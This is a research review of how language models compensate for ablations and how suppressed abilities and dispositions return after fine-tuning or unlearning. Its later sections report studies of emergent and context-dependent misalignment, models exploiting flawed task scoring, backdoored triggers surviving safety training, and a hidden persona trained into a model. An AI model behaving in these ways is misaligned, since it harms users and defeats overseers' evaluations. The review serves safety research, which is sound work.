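Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly across tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

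Some of the compensation came from a part of the model that does no task-specific work. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and all the remaining contributions grow:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

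Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, although no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

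They also traced part of the feed-forward response to small numbers of neurons. If an early component adds $x$ to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, ablating the component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only $0.3x$. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron in the last layer often offset 10% or more of the ablated head's effect, but the neuron differed from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear mechanism.

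### Backups and counterweights

Two explanations for self-repair have different implications for redundancy. A spare component may become active when the main one fails, or a component that was already counteracting the main one may have less to counteract after the ablation. A single ablation can't distinguish these explanations because it compares only two conditions.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the strength of a signal instead of deleting it. They asked four models with seven to nine billion weights whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of its preference for the right verdict. They set these neurons to values along a scale $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. For each later direction $r$, they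 measured its contribution $E_r$ to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Of the 81 later directions that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52, making those directions counterweights. For example, a direction with an own value of 2 and a slope of −3 contributes −1 in the intact model and 2 once the signal is removed. Ahmad and colleagues also fitted lines at three settings and used them to predict contributions at held-out settings, with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. If a spare part had switched on at some threshold, the contributions would have bent away from a straight line.

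Ahmad and colleagues argue from this that self-repair does have a single explanation. Their evidence is good for the directions they tested, but they chose directions that write words for truth or falsity and tested the large models on only one task. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. That need not contradict the earlier 30%, which is a share of a different quantity, measured on ordinary text.

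Components also often oppose each other in models that nobody has ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they removed a layer's output, the next layer often added some of it back. OLMo 7B did not show this pattern after 5% of its training but did after 21%, so it learned the pattern during pretraining. Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2, which does not show the pattern, so layer-by-layer correction can't be the only cause of self-repair.

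That first case involved sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2-small completes with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, do much of the copying of the right name from earlier in the sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model normally favours the right name over the wrong one by 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each group alone.

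Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component on every measurement of it in the intact model. To find backups, they measured how much the effect of ablating each head grew after they removed the three name movers. This method identified the eight known backups far better than methods that examine only the intact model.

A direction can look dormant even though its response is linear throughout, so the word "dormant" may overstate how much it acts like a switch. In Ahmad and colleagues' formula, a direction with an own value of 2 and a slope of −2 contributes nothing in the intact model and 2 when the signal disappears. They tested ten heads in GPT-2-small on the same naming task, and seven fitted the line, all of them counterweights.

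### Retraining after deletion

Retraining a model after deleting weights allows much larger changes. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned three small models to label names of people, places and organisations. They ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models on the labelling task. The scores below combine precision and recall on all kinds of names and have a maximum of 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

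| Stage | DistilBERT, top half pruned | DistilGPT2, top half pruned | DistilGPT2, random half pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT went from near-total failure to almost its original score after two epochs of retraining. The concept of place names also seemed to move between layers. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names, at 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and layer 4 had the largest, at 20%. Some of this shift occurred because pruning removed the most neurons from the last layers, but responses in layer 4 also strengthened during retraining. In DistilGPT2, the concept became concentrated in layers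 4 and 5, and in GPT-2 it spread fairly evenly.

Neurons that took on the concept had often responded to similar concepts before. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded most to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs its strongest words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight epochs "Bronze" was back among them. Lo and colleagues suggest that related meanings prime a neuron for relearning, though they warn that the relation is loose.

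The experiment shows that a model can rebuild an ability without the neurons that used to support it. It provides weaker evidence that the concept survived the pruning, because the model could have relearned it from the thousands of labelled place names in the retraining data. The original fine-tuning took only three epochs, so two epochs of retraining is not clearly faster. A fair comparison would give the same retraining to an equally small network that had never learned the task.

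The DistilGPT2 results raise another doubt, because pruning the neurons most associated with place names lowered the score by 0.049 points, while pruning random ones lowered it by 0.224. Responding strongly to a concept evidently did not make a neuron important for the task, so the ranking may have missed much of what the model was using.

### Damage that the ablation itself causes

Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is. Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is, by creating activations that never occurred in training and so disrupting unrelated functions. This spoofing caused most of the damage in Li and Janson's tests of zeroing. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) warn in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that a fall in performance after zeroing does not by itself show that the component mattered.

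*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. Setting to zero the 1% of weights that mattered most across several languages in Qwen2.5-7B raised its perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model is choosing. Qwen's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so a model that guessed evenly among them would have scored about 150,000. The lesioned model was confidently wrong, which missing knowledge alone can't explain, although the zeroed weights may well have held a great deal of knowledge. Lesions aimed at single languages were much more selective and left the model working overall.

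In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison with brain damage to aphasia, a loss of language ability after brain injury. Its symptoms have long helped neurologists work out what different brain regions do. Roll and colleagues zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one part of one layer, in five models with about a billion weights each. They had another language model check 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia, and compared the outputs with 6,000 texts, most of them from people with aphasia.

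Damage to feed-forward blocks led somewhat more often to vague or off-topic text, and damage to attention led somewhat more often to problems resembling faulty pronunciation and halting speech. The symptoms of both kinds of damage differed far more from human aphasia than from each other. The damaged models got stuck in repetition in 43.4% of outputs, compared with 10.9% of the human texts, but they almost never had trouble finding words, a problem that appeared in 22.2% of the human texts. After damage to one attention layer, a model asked to describe a scene kept repeating that the boy was pushing the girl. The repeated sentence is grammatical, so the symptom is little evidence of what those weights do in normal use. Roll and colleagues interpret their results as a "controlled stress test", not as a map of each component's function.

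Replacing weights with their average instead of zero gave similar results, so it is less likely that the zeros alone were responsible. In a model with seven billion weights, however, damage to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. A function can therefore appear to depend on one layer in a small model but on no single layer in a larger one.

### Matching lesions for severity

If one lesion impairs grammar and another does not, the difference may only be that the first did more damage. Removing the same number of components in each lesion does not solve this. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), targeted lesions to 2% of components produced output resembling particular types of aphasia, while random lesions of the same size left the output mostly coherent. Because the targeted lesions did more harm, the comparison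 can't show whether the deficit was specific or just severe. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) also casts doubt on whether the different types have separate mechanisms. Lesions that produced two classic types of aphasia had 517 attention heads in common, against 165 expected by chance.

Roll and colleagues still found a difference between attention and feed-forward lesions when they compared lesions that had caused similar numbers of symptoms. They acknowledge that this comparison does not fully control for how much each lesion impaired the model.

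Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, tested whether some components matter more for recognising correct text and others for producing it, as some brain injuries affect only reading or only writing. The study measured the severity of each ablation separately, by how far it shifted the model's next-token probabilities. Three measures of selectivity mainly tracked the size of the lesion, and were highest for the most destructive lesions.

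Matching for severity revealed a further problem. Damage to recognition and damage to production went together even among equally severe lesions, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.48, which looked like evidence of a shared mechanism. But the two scores were

$$\text{recognition}=a-b,\qquad \text{production}=a-c$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the log-probabilities of the right answer, a wrong alternative and the model's top choice. If an ablation lowers $a$ by 2 and changes nothing else, both scores fall by 2. Changes in $a$ accounted for 96% of the variation in damage to production and 57% of that in damage to recognition. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the claim that the abilities were coupled, and concluded that scores based on the same next-token probabilities could not isolate either one.

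Gong and colleagues ran a successful control. From 5,000 random sets of three heads in GPT-2-small, they selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in their depth in the network, the damage their removal caused, and how much it shifted the output. The method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time when the real name movers were removed, but only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance, when the matched sets were removed. The backups therefore responded to the loss of those particular heads rather than to damage in general.

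### Necessity, redundancy and storage

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. An ablation supports this when the replacement value could plausibly have occurred in the model and an equally severe ablation elsewhere harms the behaviour less. A component can be active in the intact model even if ablating it has little effect, as with the three name movers. A large effect does not show that the component can produce the behaviour by itself. Testing that requires ablating everything else, which is how Hanna and colleagues check the sets of components they identify for each task.

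Redundancy takes at least two ablations to detect. If $\Delta$ is the damage from an ablation, one looks for

$$\Delta(A,B)>\Delta(A)+\Delta(B)$$

which suggests that each component covers for the other. Two lesions that a model can tolerate separately might also push it into unfamiliar activations together, so this test needs a matched control too. And even genuine compensation need not mean that the model has two copies of anything. A counterweight that relaxes, or a change of scale in the last step, can preserve an answer without containing the information that produced it.

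Ablation is least informative about what the weights store. The name mover heads are important for completing the sentence with "Mary", but they only copy the name from the prompt. When the model does have to store a fact, and deleting a component makes the answer disappear, the component's weights may have held the fact or may have carried it from somewhere else that is still intact. Deeb and Roger's retraining test could help distinguish these cases. If retraining on some of the lost facts brought back the others, those must have been stored in the weights that remained.

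## Recovery of dispositions after fine-tuning

A disposition has no right answer to test for, so researchers measure how often a model behaves in a certain way, and the result depends on the situations they try. Fine-tuning may remove a good tendency that later returns, or seem to remove a bad one that is still there.

### Toxicity after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared the internals of GPT-2-medium, a small model, before and after training it to be less toxic. To find the weights behind the toxicity, they first trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations, which it did with 94% accuracy. They then searched the feed-forward blocks for neurons whose output points in the same direction as the classifier's weight vector.

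The output of a feed-forward block is a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, $k_i$ determines which inputs activate neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones to values near zero. Several of the $v_i$ promoted insults and swear words. When Lee and colleagues subtracted a scaled copy of one of them from the last layer's activations, the model's toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.305, so these vectors can influence the behaviour.

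They then trained the model on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations with direct preference optimisation, the method from which Zhang and colleagues derived NPO. After about 6,000 pairs, the toxicity score was 0.208, and perplexity on ordinary text had risen only from 21.7 to 23.3. But the model's weights, including the toxic vectors, had hardly changed.

Training had instead changed the input to the toxic neurons. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shift the residual stream out of the region where those neurons respond. Suppose that $x\cdot k_i$ was 3 before training and is −0.1 afterwards. The factor multiplying $v_i$ falls from about 3 to about −0.05, so the neuron adds almost nothing, although neither $k_i$ nor $v_i$ has changed. Much of the shift comes from neurons that are nearly inactive on these prompts. Training moved their $v_i$ in the opposite direction to the shift,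 but the factors multiplying those $v_i$ are small and negative, so the changes in their outputs point in the direction of the shift.

The model's toxicity was suppressed, so it resembles a masked disposition more than a lost one. Lee and colleagues confirmed the explanation by restoring the toxicity score to 0.458 without further training. They suspect that the changes are small and scattered because a term in the training loss penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If so, a method without that term might change the model differently. Toxicity is also unusually easy to locate because it shows in particular words. Flattery or deceit may not depend on a few identifiable neurons.

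### A pull towards pretraining

A small amount of fine-tuning can undo safety training, even when the new examples are harmless. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that this happens because language models are elastic, meaning they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing text, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer digits to encode. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller set of alignment data, and $D_3$ a still smaller set of new examples. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses the first two sets, and $l$ is the size of $D_3$ relative to $D_2$, then

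$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\cdot\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means equal up to a constant factor. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, new examples worsen the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one further.

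The experiments matter more than the proof. The theorem describes one model fitted to all three sets together, whereas developers train on them one after another, and the order affects the model's weights. The theorem also assumes that the frequencies of different texts follow a particular distribution, an assumption that Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation.

In the first, they saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each version on text produced by another. Training a later version on an earlier version's text gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets, though some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different target texts, so part of the difference may come from earlier versions writing more predictable text.

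In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe replies and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe replies started out safer, but their safety declined faster and they ended up less safe than the others. The decline then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the models approaching their pretraining behaviour. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

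A model that starts out safer has more safety to lose, which could explain the faster decline but not the worse final score. Still, the second stage of training taught unsafe replies directly, so these models may have learned a new behaviour as well as reverting to an old one. The experiment again lacks a comparison with a never-trained model, which here would be a pretrained model given the unsafe replies without any safe ones first. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. Reversion explains that result even less completely, because a pretrained model has no obvious leaning towards negative reviews.

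*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this theory. It attributes most of the reversion to fine-tuning examples whose target answers differ greatly from the aligned model's predictions.

### Re-aligning a misaligned model

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer 6,000 coding requests with insecure code, and the model began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples is called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, reports the same effect when models were trained on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

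Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers suggest that the model learns many such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens one of them because that character makes those answers more likely.

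Wang and colleagues then tried to reverse the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code. Further training on secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1% in 35 steps of four examples each, which makes 140 examples, although they report 120. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%.

The health result is more informative because correct answers about hangovers or medicines contain little that could teach a model not to recommend bank robbery. Most of the good behaviour must therefore have come from what the model already had, which means the insecure code had suppressed the good disposition rather than removed it. Biosecurity knowledge similarly returned after training on school mathematics.

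It is less clear whether re-alignment removed the bad disposition. After training on health advice, the toxic persona feature became less active but stayed above its original level. The model also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one re-aligned on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on a different subject mainly suppresses the spread of the misalignment, whereas training on the original subject reverses more of what caused it. On a broader set of tests, every kind of bad behaviour declined during re-alignment, but some kinds were still above their original levels after 180 steps.

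Other results give some reason to take the leftover activity seriously, though it could be harmless. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the feature became more active with as little as 5% bad examples, but misaligned answers did not appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests. The model gave no misaligned answers on the main evaluation, but its toxic persona feature was more active and it was more deceptive in other tests. Higher activity in the feature can therefore accompany bad behaviour that the main evaluation misses. It doesn't show how easily the misalignment would come back. Testing that would require retraining the re-aligned model and an untouched one on the same bad examples.

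The difference between the 6,000 examples used to misalign the model and the 140 used to re-align it does not measure savings, because the model may have become misaligned well before the last of the 6,000 and the experiment had no never-trained model for comparison. Wang and colleagues also caution that their result applies only to this type of misalignment. What quick re-alignment implies about whether a model cares about people's values is a separate question.

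### Misalignment that depends on context

A model can pass the usual questions and fail when the same questions are asked in a different form. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in varying proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each mixture. They tested the models on eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, with 100 answers to each. They asked each question both plainly and with an instruction to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string. The template resembles the coding data but contains no harmful request.

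On the plain questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. With the code-like instruction, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%. The corresponding rates for GPT-4.1 were higher, at 31.2% and 43.3%. The misaligned answers were as wide-ranging as in ordinary emergent misalignment and were not about code, but they appeared mainly when the prompt resembled the insecure code in the training data.

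The cue can also be a topic. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. It then gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

In these experiments the model was trained on good and bad examples together, so it could learn from the start to behave differently in different contexts, and the bad tendency was never trained away. To test whether later training would remove it, Dubiński and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. After all 10,000 conversations, misaligned answers fell to 0.1% or less on the plain questions and to 0.41% with the code-like instruction.

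This second trace is very weak. The 0.41% is about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers each, three training runs), and those ten were concentrated on two of the questions. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Similar results with another benign dataset and with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, make it less likely that the trace is noise, but the rate is far below the 22.3% that remained when good and bad examples were mixed. The code-like instruction no longer brought out most of the behavior it once had, even though the later training used conversations rather than code. Testing one trigger can't show whether the rest was gone or only dormant.

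Dubiński and colleagues also describe a larger effect in more realistic training, which MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025. During reinforcement learning, models learned to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on agentic tasks, where a model takes actions instead of only answering questions. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this context-dependent misalignment. The safety training had apparently changed behaviour mainly in situations like its examples.

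Dubiński and colleagues compare such cases to deliberately planted triggers, or backdoors. They cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoored behaviour sometimes survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against adversarial prompts. Unlike someone who plants a trigger, a developer who trains on bad examples by accident does not know what to test.

Even a precaution taken during training can create triggers. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so the model has less reason to learn it as a general tendency. Dubiński and colleagues tested this on a dataset that gives GPT-4.1 a hidden Hitler persona. When asked their names, models trained without the precaution answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Most of the inoculated models rarely or never did so by default, but they did so almost every time when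 given the inoculating instruction, which told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at a substantial rate, so a trigger's wording can matter more than its meaning.

### Erosion or amplification

Two accounts could explain why fine-tuning makes a well-behaved model misaligned. On the erosion account, the model loses some of its alignment training and drifts back towards its pretrained state, much as the theory of elasticity predicts. On the amplification account, fine-tuning strengthens a particular bad tendency already latent in the model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, tested both accounts on the same models, mainly the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

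They measured $\Delta$, the average change in a model's activations during fine-tuning, and compared its direction with $\hat A$, which runs from the pretrained model to the same model after alignment training, and $\hat P$, which runs from aligned to misaligned responses. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Erosion should make $\cos(\Delta,\hat A)$ negative, and amplification should make $\cos(\Delta,\hat P)$ positive. $\hat A$ and $\hat P$ were almost at right angles, so the two cosines could vary almost independently.

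Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the aligned model on either insecure or secure code, and changed either all its weights or only a small adapter. All four versions had moved back towards the pretrained model by nearly the same amount, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80. They differed along the other direction:

| Fine-tuning | Movement towards misaligned responses | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
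| Adapter, insecure code | +0.11 | 3.4% |
| Adapter, secure code | about 0 | 0.1% |
| All weights, insecure code | −0.07 | 0.3% |
| All weights, secure code | −0.07 | 0.2% |

Only the model that had moved towards misaligned responses had a noticeable rate of misalignment. The other three had drifted back just as far and behaved well, so the drift alone did not cause the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt also trained an adapter on insecure code for the purely pretrained model, which had no alignment training to lose, and 1.8% of the answers were still misaligned. Wang and colleagues similarly found strong emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

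These results don't refute Ji and colleagues. Elasticity roughly predicts the uniform movement back towards the pretrained model, although that movement may partly reflect a change of format, since Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned on plain text instead of the chat format. The two accounts may also explain different changes in behaviour. A model that has drifted back may stop declining harmful requests without becoming malicious towards people who ask harmless questions. The misalignment score in these experiments measures such malice, while Ji and colleagues scored the safety of replies in general.

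To test whether the misaligned direction causes misalignment, Drake and Eberstadt took it from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random direction. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction roughly halved the misalignment, from 21% to 10%, so the rest must have had another cause. When they pushed a model away from the direction while training it on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. The direction therefore contributes to misalignment, but suppressing it during training can make the misalignment worse. These results come from one family of models, and the rates in the main comparison are low.

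If amplification is right, the basis for the bad disposition exists before the bad training and may remain after that training is reversed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) supports the first claim. Nadaf asked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to read the same text as the words of a reckless speaker and of a cautious one, and recorded how its activations differed. The model had no bad fine-tuning, but adding the resulting directions to its activations made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Random directions of the same size had no such effect.

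Nadaf also tried to edit the bad disposition out of the weights. Subtracting the relevant component from three misaligned models had no effect, perhaps because that component made up only 0.3% of the weight change. In another edit, Nadaf blocked the weights from writing along the reckless directions, then measured how strongly those directions had to be added back before the model preferred misaligned answers. The edited model needed the same strength as an unedited one, whereas removing the disposition should have increased the strength needed. A trigger prompt also raised the edited model's preference for misaligned answers, though Nadaf tested this at only one setting.

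The edit clearly did not remove the model's capacity for misalignment. But the same push also produces misalignment in a model that never had the bad fine-tuning, so this test can't show whether a bad disposition survived the edit or the model only kept the capacity it had before that fine-tuning.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that a strengthened persona is the whole explanation. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on harmless but false statements, such as wrong answers to math problems. The model learned to give wrong answers, but it still assigned higher probability to the right ones in multiple-choice questions. The more obviously wrong the training answers were, the more misaligned the model became on unrelated subjects, with the rate of misalignment rising from 4% to over 60%.

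In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the model one false fact at a time, using two kinds of training data. The first contained instructions to assert the falsehood, and the second described a coherent world in which it was true. The first kind caused more misalignment for 11 of 12 facts, although the two looked equally suspicious when compared with directions for traits such as dishonesty. Misalignment was highest where a probe of the activations found the strongest remaining representation of the true fact, which suggests that the training did the most harm when it changed what the model said without removing the true fact.

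## Methods that come closer to removal

Most unlearning slightly changes the weights of a model that already holds the knowledge, which probably explains why the knowledge often comes back. Some researchers have had more success by moving a model's behaviour into new weights, and others by intervening during pretraining.

### Same outputs, different weights

Lee and colleagues tested whether a model that behaves like a never-trained one has also lost the knowledge. They trained a small language model, with 100 million weights, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model of the same design on the English alone, so it served as the never-trained model for Korean. The bilingual model then learned to reproduce the English-only model's predictions in both languages. Researchers call this distillation, with the copied model as the teacher and the copying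 model as the student. The quantity to minimise was

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_y p_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{student}}(y\mid x)}$$

which is zero only if both models give every possible next token the same probability. A second student, which started from random weights, received the same training. The divergence fell almost to zero for both students.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and keeping the best result. The student that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the English-only model, while the student that started from random weights was about as slow as the English-only model. The same thing happened with a model of 300 million weights that had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

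Since the two students made nearly the same predictions, the difference must have come from their weights. A network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this is possible. Its output is $ab$, its target is 1 and its loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. If $a$ is zero, the output is zero whatever the value of $b$, so no test of the outputs can distinguish networks that differ only in $b$. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 then adds $0.01b$ to $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. If $b$ is 10, $a$ becomes 0.1 and the output reaches the target in that one step. If $b$ is 0.1, $a$ becomes 0.001 and the output is only 0.0001. The large $b$ resembles the toxic neurons in GPT-2-medium, which preference training left intact but without the input that activates them.

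Behavioural tests can't establish what a model stores, even when they compare it with a model that was never trained on the data to be forgotten. A model could pass TOFU's statistical test, which compares its answer probabilities with those of such a model, and still have every fact it was meant to forget in its weights.

### Distillation into new weights

The random-start student suggests a method of removal, but a developer who already had a model never trained on the forget set would not need to remove anything. Lee and colleagues therefore used an unlearned model as the teacher. They suppressed either Korean or multiplication and division, using gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt, which trains the model to assign equal probability to every token on forget-set text. They then distilled the unlearned model into a student with random weights. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs,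 which no longer show the suppressed ability.

These students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. How much distillation helped depended on the quality of the teacher. In arithmetic, MaxEnt left 80% accuracy on the retained operations and 1.3% on the forgotten ones, while RMU left 62% and 6.8%. Distillation helped less after RMU than after MaxEnt.

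Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. They call this method UNDO, for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs". The copy's weights are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the weights after unlearning and $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 and gains 6% of a random number. The unlearned model then teaches the damaged copy until the copy has at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the retained material, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

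Damaging the model more made relearning slower, but repairing it then took more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO made the model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% as much computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

The amount of noise made little difference at most settings, and shrinking the weights without noise also worked. Shrinking alone destroys no information, as with the linear network whose weights were halved, so the removal must happen during the distillation that follows, when new training overwrites the weakened weights. Longer distillation probably overwrites them more completely.

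For WMDP, Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Google's Gemma-2-2B with $\alpha=0.25$ and no noise. It slowed relearning, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They blame the short distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. So far, UNDO has closely matched a model never trained on the unlearned material only in small models, and for broad skills rather than single facts.

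### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer who filters a subject out of the pretraining data has nothing to remove afterwards. The resulting model has never been trained on that subject, so it also provides the comparison that most tests of unlearning pretraining knowledge lack.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to keep them from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. For some models, they removed whole documents that a classifier had marked as medical. For others, they filtered individual tokens, since an article about farming may contain a sentence about disease. In one version, they left the medical tokens in the input but did not train the model to predict them, which is called loss masking. In another, they replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

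They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to reach this level as the model treated with RMU. The model trained with loss masking needed three times as many, and the one trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many. The gap between RMU and filtering grew with model size.

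If each filtered model in turn is the never-trained model, the RMU model's savings are

$$1-\tfrac{1}{13}=92\%,\qquad 1-\tfrac{1}{3}=67\%,\qquad 1-\tfrac{1}{1.5}=33\%$$

The same unlearned model can thus seem to have kept most of its medical knowledge or only a modest part of it. The lowest figure is the least reliable, because document filtering leaves a good deal of medical content in the training data. Rathi and Radford cite the early example of GPT-2, which learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. They estimate that their largest document-filtered model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. With token removal, the fraction was less than one seven-thousandth.

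Rathi and Radford also found that a simple classifier could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens almost as well using the filtered models' activations as using the unfiltered model's. It did poorly at separating neurology from infectious disease. A model can evidently represent a subject without knowing much about it, so finding the subject in an unlearned model's activations is weak evidence that the knowledge survived.

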